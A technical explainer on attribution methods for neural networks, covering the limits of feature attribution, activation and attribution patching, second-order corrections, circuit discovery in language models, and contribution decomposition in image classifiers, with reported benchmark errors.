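Even with a good baseline and enough steps, a positive attribution does not mean that increasing the input would increase the output. For example, suppose the baseline is 0 and the explained input is 1. The function f(x) = x and the function g(x), which equals 3x up to x = ½ and 2 − x after that, both go from 0 to 1, so every complete method gives the input an attribution of 1 in both cases. But increasing x slightly above 1 would raise f and lower g.

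Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) generalise this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proving that complete and linear methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing when used to infer how a model behaves. The result requires a sufficiently rich class of models, a condition neural networks easily meet. It covers questions such as how the output responds to small changes in an input, whether the model relies on a spurious feature, and what a person would have to change to get a different decision.

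The theorem shows only what is possible, and in a typical trained network the slope at the input and the average slope may well agree. It also doesn't make the attributions wrong as an account of the change from the baseline. In the example, the input did account for the whole rise from 0 to 1 in both functions. The mistake is to read that number as a forecast. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and answering it by running the model on changed inputs, which can work better than a complicated attribution method.

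Ancona and colleagues make the same distinction with an investment model in which the final capital is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. Someone who puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second ends up with 115,000, of which 105,000 came from the first. But the next dollar should go into the second. In a linear model, the same coefficients determine both how much each investment contributed and how much another dollar would add. In a nonlinear model, explaining the total requires averaging the gradient over the whole path from the baseline. The gradient at the input explains the total badly, but it does give the effect of a small enough change.

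## One-step estimates for hidden components, and their corrections

Attribution can also divide a change in output among a network's hidden components, such as the neurons and attention heads of a language model. Researchers use this to find which components carry out a task, for instance recalling a fact. They can check the answer directly by replacing one component's activation, rerunning the rest of the network and measuring how much the output changes.

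### Activation patching

This experiment, called activation patching, compares two prompts that differ in the detail under study. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use one prompt that gives Barcelona as the city and Spain as the country, and another with Beijing and China. They store the model's activations on both prompts. Then they run the model on the Barcelona prompt again, but give one component the activation it had on the Beijing prompt. If "Spain" becomes much less likely, the component mattered.

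The result is exact, but every component needs its own run. A neuron can play a different role at each token, so Kramár and colleagues count it separately at each position. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, that gives 2.7 billion neurons to test in the language model Chinchilla 70B. Averaging over many pairs of prompts multiplies the number of runs.

### One step in a hidden activation

Attribution patching avoids the reruns by taking a first-order Taylor step. Let a be a component's activation on the first prompt and a′ its activation on the second. Let M(a) be the output score as a function of that activation alone. Activation patching measures M(a′) − M(a), and expanding M around a gives

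M(a′) − M(a) = ∇M(a) · (a′ − a) + ε

Attribution patching drops the remainder ε. One backward pass supplies the gradient for every activation in the network, so scoring all the components takes two forward passes and one backward pass. If a′ is zero, the estimate is gradient times input applied to a hidden activation, with the sign reversed.

Attribution patching also has the errors of a single first-order step. If patching lowers the weighted sum of the logistic unit from the earlier example from 4 to 0, attribution patching predicts that the output will fall by 0.071, but the actual fall is 0.482.

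It also matters where the step starts. Patching a neuron before or after its activation function has the same effect on the model, but a step that starts after the function doesn't have to approximate it. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch after it. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that in Pythia-410M, a small language model, the median error was 35.2% for estimates that start before the activation function and 4.3% for those that start after it. Starting after the function uses the actual change in the neuron's output, which replaces the local slope with the secant slope, as DeepLIFT does, and requires no extra computation.

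### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues' AtP* method addresses two cases where attribution patching misses an important component. One is saturated attention, where the gradient for a query or key is close to zero even though substituting the query or key from the other prompt may change the attention weight a lot.

AtP* recomputes the softmax with the query or key from the other prompt, then multiplies the actual change in the attention weights by the gradient of the output with respect to those weights. If attention scores of 4 and 0 become 0 and 0, the first weight falls by 0.482, and AtP* uses this figure instead of the linear estimate of 0.071. The linear approximation then covers only the network after the softmax. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

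The other situation is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and when these two effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one of them can hide the component. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the one-step estimate overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

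AtP* guards against this with GradDrop, which blocks the gradient through one layer, recomputes all the estimates, and repeats this for every layer. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect raises the estimate in the example from 0.01 to 1.00. GradDrop then averages the absolute values of the estimates, so the result is a score for ranking components, no longer an estimate of the effect. GradDrop adds one backward pass per layer, or about half that if the passes reuse intermediate results.

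In one test, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of three badly underrated neurons. Two of them had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which is consistent with cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation doesn't explain why it was underrated.

Kramár and colleagues worry more about missed components than about false alarms, because patching the top-ranked components exposes those. They therefore counted how many forward passes each method needed to find and confirm the components with the largest effects. On Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching beat every alternative that didn't use gradients, such as patching random groups of components. AtP* did even better, mostly because of the softmax fix. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompt pairs, since cancellation tends to depend on the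 prompt.

### Moving one component or all of them

Averaging the gradient over several points, as Integrated Gradients does for inputs, also works for hidden activations. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) apply this method to features, which are activation patterns that a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, has learned to pick out. To estimate the effect of setting a feature to zero, they average the gradient over several values between the feature's actual activation and zero.

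If everything else stays fixed and the steps are small enough, the average gives the effect that activation patching measures. But giving each component its own path takes a forward and a backward pass at every step, while activation patching gets the exact answer from one forward pass. So averaging saves time only if many components share the same passes.

EAP-IG, a 2024 method by Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Yonatan Belinkov, moves from one prompt to the other in S steps, changing all the components together, and averages their gradients over the steps. All the components share the same S forward and S backward passes, however many components there are.

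Zhang and Wang point out that the joint path and the isolated path measure different things. The isolated effect predicts what happens if one component changes, while the joint attribution divides the whole score difference between the prompts among the components. Suppose the score is the product of two activations, M = h₁h₂, and both activations are 1 on the first prompt and 0 on the second. As with products of inputs, patching either one lowers the score by 1, and so does patching both. Each component therefore has an isolated effect of −1 but an attribution of only −½ along the joint path. One step gives the isolated effect exactly here, because the score is linear in each activation when the other is fixed.

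Relevance patching (RelP), introduced by Farnoush Rezaei Jafari and colleagues in 2025, keeps the low compute requirements of attribution patching. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes it as the same product used in attribution patching, with LRP coefficients in place of the gradient. One modified backward pass supplies all the coefficients, so they needn't match the average slope between the two prompts.

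### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang keep the next term of the Taylor expansion. With δ = a′ − a, the estimate becomes

∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the component's activation. This matrix can be very large, but the correction needs only its product with δ. One backward pass gives the gradient, and a second pass differentiates the gradient's dot product with δ, which yields Hδ. This is a Hessian-vector product, or HVP.

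The remaining error is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6, where L₃ bounds how fast H changes along the patch. This error can still be large for a large patch. In the logistic example, the second-order estimate is 0.207, while the true value is 0.482. Zhang and Wang therefore split the patch into K equal sub-steps and correct each one, which reduces the bound by a factor of K². Two sub-steps give 0.439 and four give 0.479.

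Done separately for each component, the correction takes one forward and two backward passes. That is more than activation patching needs for the exact effect, so the correction is worthwhile only if components share passes. Zhang and Wang describe such a version, which computes one product for all the components at once and reads off each component's part. But component i's part is then

δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + the sum of δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ over all other components j

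and only the first term belongs to the isolated effect. In the example M = h₁h₂, the first term is zero and the one-step estimate of −1 is already right. The shared product adds ½ to it, which gives −½, the joint answer. Zhang and Wang prove their error guarantee for isolated patches, so it doesn't cover the shared version.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) gives each component's change a random sign and averages the products over several draws. The cross terms then average to zero, although they add noise when there are few draws.

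The methods compare as follows for one pair of prompts, with S steps on a path:

| Method | What it estimates | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | isolated effect, exactly | 1 forward per component |
| Attribution patching | isolated effect | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| AtP* | size of the isolated effect, for ranking | as above, plus under 2 forward and 1 backward per layer |
| Averaged gradient, separate paths | isolated effect | S forward and S backward per component |
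| EAP-IG | share of the joint change | S forward and S backward |
| HVP, separate | isolated effect | 1 forward and 2 backward per component |
| HVP, shared | isolated effect mixed with interactions | 1 forward and 2 backward |
| RelP | isolated effect, with LRP coefficients | 2 forward, 1 backward |

### Errors in trained language models

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on three tasks and five model families, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Gemma-2-9B. In the names task, John and Mary go to a store, John gives someone a drink, and the model should complete the sentence with "Mary". In the years task, a war began in a given year, and the model has to complete a later year. In the third task, the model has to complete factual statements. They made the second prompt by swapping a name in the names task and by replacing one token with a random one in the other two.

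They report the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. These are 8 of their 14 combinations of model and task:

| Model and task | One step | HVP | HVP, 5 sub-steps | Integrated Gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2, years | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
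| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |

Correcting the estimate with a single Hessian-vector product (HVP) lowered the error for every combination of model and task except the names task on Pythia-410M, where the error more than doubled. The patch there was too large for a second-order expansion, and using sub-steps fixed the problem. With equal compute, five sub-steps and ten steps of Integrated Gradients were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, and the sub-steps did better on the other two.

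GIM, which corrects the gradient for redundant attention scores, was less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. GIM is designed to estimate the joint effect of the redundant scores, so a test of isolated effects puts it at a disadvantage. Zhang and Wang also report an error of 1.0% on attention heads, against 2.9% for AtP*. But they used their own implementation of AtP*, and their description of GradDrop differs from the original.

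On the factual task, every method has a large error. This is odd for Integrated Gradients, because an isolated path with enough steps should reproduce the patching effect exactly. On Pythia-410M, increasing the steps from 10 to 35 raised the error from 17.3% to 18.5%. Curvature can't explain that, since more steps should reduce its effect. Perhaps the estimates and the measurements differed in some other way.

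The stated compute requirements are also hard to reconcile. Zhang and Wang say that, for one head, five sub-steps take as much compute as ten steps of Integrated Gradients. They ran the sub-steps on Llama-3.1-8B but call Integrated Gradients infeasible there because it would take about 25 GPU-days per task. This makes sense only if the heads shared passes in the second-order runs, and the shared version mixes in interactions. Activation patching would need one forward pass for each of the model's 1,024 heads, a tenth as many as Integrated Gradients.

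One-step estimates are much more accurate for typical components than for the most important ones. In four models, the median error over all attention heads was between 4% and 7%, and the HVP correction reduced it to around 1%. For sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2, the one-step estimates already correlated with the measured effects at 0.9996 or higher.

A large error on one important head can change the conclusion. On the names task, a GPT-2 head that detects repeated tokens had a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The Hessian-vector product (HVP) correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, but hardly changed the overall ranking of heads.

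### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the rest of the network, not to the patched component's own activation function. They found that the whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction that used only the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750%.

For attention heads, the error must come from curvature later in the network, because each head's output was patched just before a linear map. For neurons, however, the paper's own figures suggest that most of the error comes from the activation function, because starting the step after it removes most of the error.

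The chain rule shows why the local correction could fail anyway. Let z be the neuron's weighted sum, G its activation function and h = G(z) its output. Then

d²M/dz² = M′(h) · G″(z) + M″(h) · G′(z)²

The tested local correction, ½G″(z)δ², leaves out M′(h), which differs in size and sign from neuron to neuron. A local correction that included this factor might have done much better.

They also propose a reliability score, the size of the second-order correction divided by the size of the one-step estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components, including 89% of those with errors above 50%. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. They suggest saving time by correcting only the flagged components, but the score includes the correction, so computing it for a component already requires the Hessian-vector product. The score can still help decide which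 components to patch exactly or correct in sub-steps.

### Using a few exact measurements

Exact patches can check the top-ranked components, and Guided-AP, the method of Zhang and colleagues, also uses them to correct the estimates of unpatched components. It relies on the finding that the one-step errors of many neurons have the same sign on a single prompt.

One correction measures the error of the estimates on a sample of neurons and adds the median error to every unmeasured estimate. It was tested on Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, by patching 256 neurons in each tested layer. Some of these were chosen from across the whole range of estimates to form the sample, and the rest were the neurons with the largest estimates. On three tasks, this gave 17% to 26% less error than spending the same time only on the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. When the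 median error was taken from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the error nearly doubled on two of the tasks.

Guided-AP also had less error than the HVP methods and Integrated Gradients for single components, at the settings tested. Sometimes Guided-AP is unnecessary. On a subject–verb agreement task, patching the 32 neurons with the largest one-step estimates reduced the total error to 1% of the total effect, in about a third of the time Guided-AP took. The names task needed 2,416 patches to reach the same accuracy, and the factual task needed 5,664.

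Errors can also recur from prompt to prompt. On factual completion, Zhang and colleagues learned each attention head's average error from a few prompts and used it to correct the head's estimated average effect on new prompts. This reduced the error by 75% to 79% in two models. But on the names task, the same procedure raised one model's error by 52%, possibly because it had mostly measured the errors of large estimates, which may not have been typical.

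### From scores to circuits

Researchers often use these scores to find a circuit, a small part of the network responsible for a task. Accurate scores for single components don't guarantee a good circuit, because the components in a circuit work together. Hanna and Mueller used averaged gradients to find circuits for two kinds of ambiguous sentence. On a scale where 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour, their circuits scored 0.20 and 3.48. They conclude that the circuits were missing important features, although the features they found could still be informative.

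The MIB benchmark (2025) tests circuits by keeping only the highest-scoring connections and comparing the result with the full model at several circuit sizes. Zhang and Wang used it to compare one-step scores, EAP-IG and the second-order correction, which they computed separately for each connection. This table gives the deviation from the full model's behaviour, so lower is better. The last two tasks are multiple-choice questions, with ARC-Easy covering school science:

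| Model and task | One step | EAP-IG | HVP | HVP, 5 sub-steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 0.0352 | 0.0321 | 0.0245 | 0.0253 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, names | 0.0407 | 0.0192 | 0.0181 | 0.0176 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MCQA | 0.0857 | 0.0703 | 0.0597 | 0.0270 |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 0.0445 | 0.0541 | 0.0509 | 0.0544 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MCQA | 0.0705 | 0.0779 | 0.0924 | 0.0509 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ARC-Easy | 0.0368 | 0.0433 | 0.0238 | 0.0168 |

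Five sub-steps beat both one step and EAP-IG in five of the six settings, even though the test removes many connections together, which might seem to favor the joint path. One step beat EAP-IG on all three Gemma tasks, and on the names task it was the best of the four.

MIB's other measure gives higher scores to circuits that perform better, even if they outperform the full model. On this measure, EAP-IG scored highest on Gemma's names task, with 3.29 against 1.28 for one step and 2.15 for five sub-steps. The choice of method therefore depends on whether a researcher wants a circuit that behaves like the model or one that does the task well.

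Li and Subramani asked whether a circuit stays the same from one example to the next, and whether it is specific to its task. They used EAP-IG and RelP on five models and six tasks, including arithmetic, logic and science questions. For each example they kept the top 10% of components. They defined the task's circuit as the components kept in at least half of the examples.

When the components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks (the layers of neurons between attention layers), the circuits were consistent. The task circuit covered a median of 89% of an example's components under EAP-IG and 78% under RelP. But the circuits were hardly specific to their tasks, since under EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Under RelP, the difference was 5.4 points.

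Single neurons showed the reverse pattern. The task circuit covered about 4% of an example's neurons, but removing it did more damage than removing another task's circuit, by 29 points under EAP-IG and 27 under RelP. A better approximation probably wouldn't make the coarse circuits task-specific. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six circuits were MLP blocks, which every task may need.

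The circuits depended heavily on the method. EAP-IG and RelP scores for the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Their circuits for the same task shared 23% of the components that appeared in either, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. This disagreement makes claims based on only one of the methods less convincing, though it doesn't show which method is closer to the true effects.

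### Contributions of hidden neurons

Measuring what a neuron contributes to the output, not just how active it is, can also help explain image classifiers. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) compute contributions for the hidden neurons of the classifier ResNet-50, then look for groups of neurons that contribute together.

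Three ways of computing a neuron's contribution agree if the network is linear. Gradient times input treats the whole network as linear. Gradient times activation uses the neuron's actual change in activation and treats only the network after it as linear. Integrated Gradients does not treat either the whole network or the part after the neuron as linear.

The earlier example of two logistic units in a row shows the difference. The whole rise of 0.479 in the final output passes through the hidden unit's output h, so that is the correct contribution of h:

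| Method | Contribution of h |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.011 |
| Gradient times activation change | 0.078 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.479 |

For a hidden layer, Integrated Gradients can follow either a straight line between the two sets of hidden activations or the curve that these activations trace as the input moves in a straight line. Along the curve, one has to multiply the gradient at each step by the activation's change during that step. Suppose h = x² and y = h², with x going from 0 to 1. Averaged over x, the gradient of y with respect to h is ⅔, so multiplying it by the total change in h gives ⅔, although y rises by 1. Adding up the products from each step gives 1.

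On 50,000 images, Integrated Gradients with ten steps took 4.1 hours, and a version of gradient times activation took 1.3 hours. On a language model with 5.4 billion parameters, they took about 8 seconds and 0.7 seconds per input, respectively. All the methods Melander and colleagues tried gave contributions that were concentrated in fewer places than the activations were.

The analysis mostly used Integrated Gradients. It examined channels, which are groups of neurons that detect the same pattern in different places. Removing the channels that contributed most to a class damaged performance on that class more selectively than removing channels chosen by activation. This supports measuring contributions, but it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by using methods that need less compute.

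In a vision transformer, even Integrated Gradients isn't complete for a single attention or MLP layer, because skip connections carry information around the layer. Removing either layer entirely from one block lowered performance by only about 10%.
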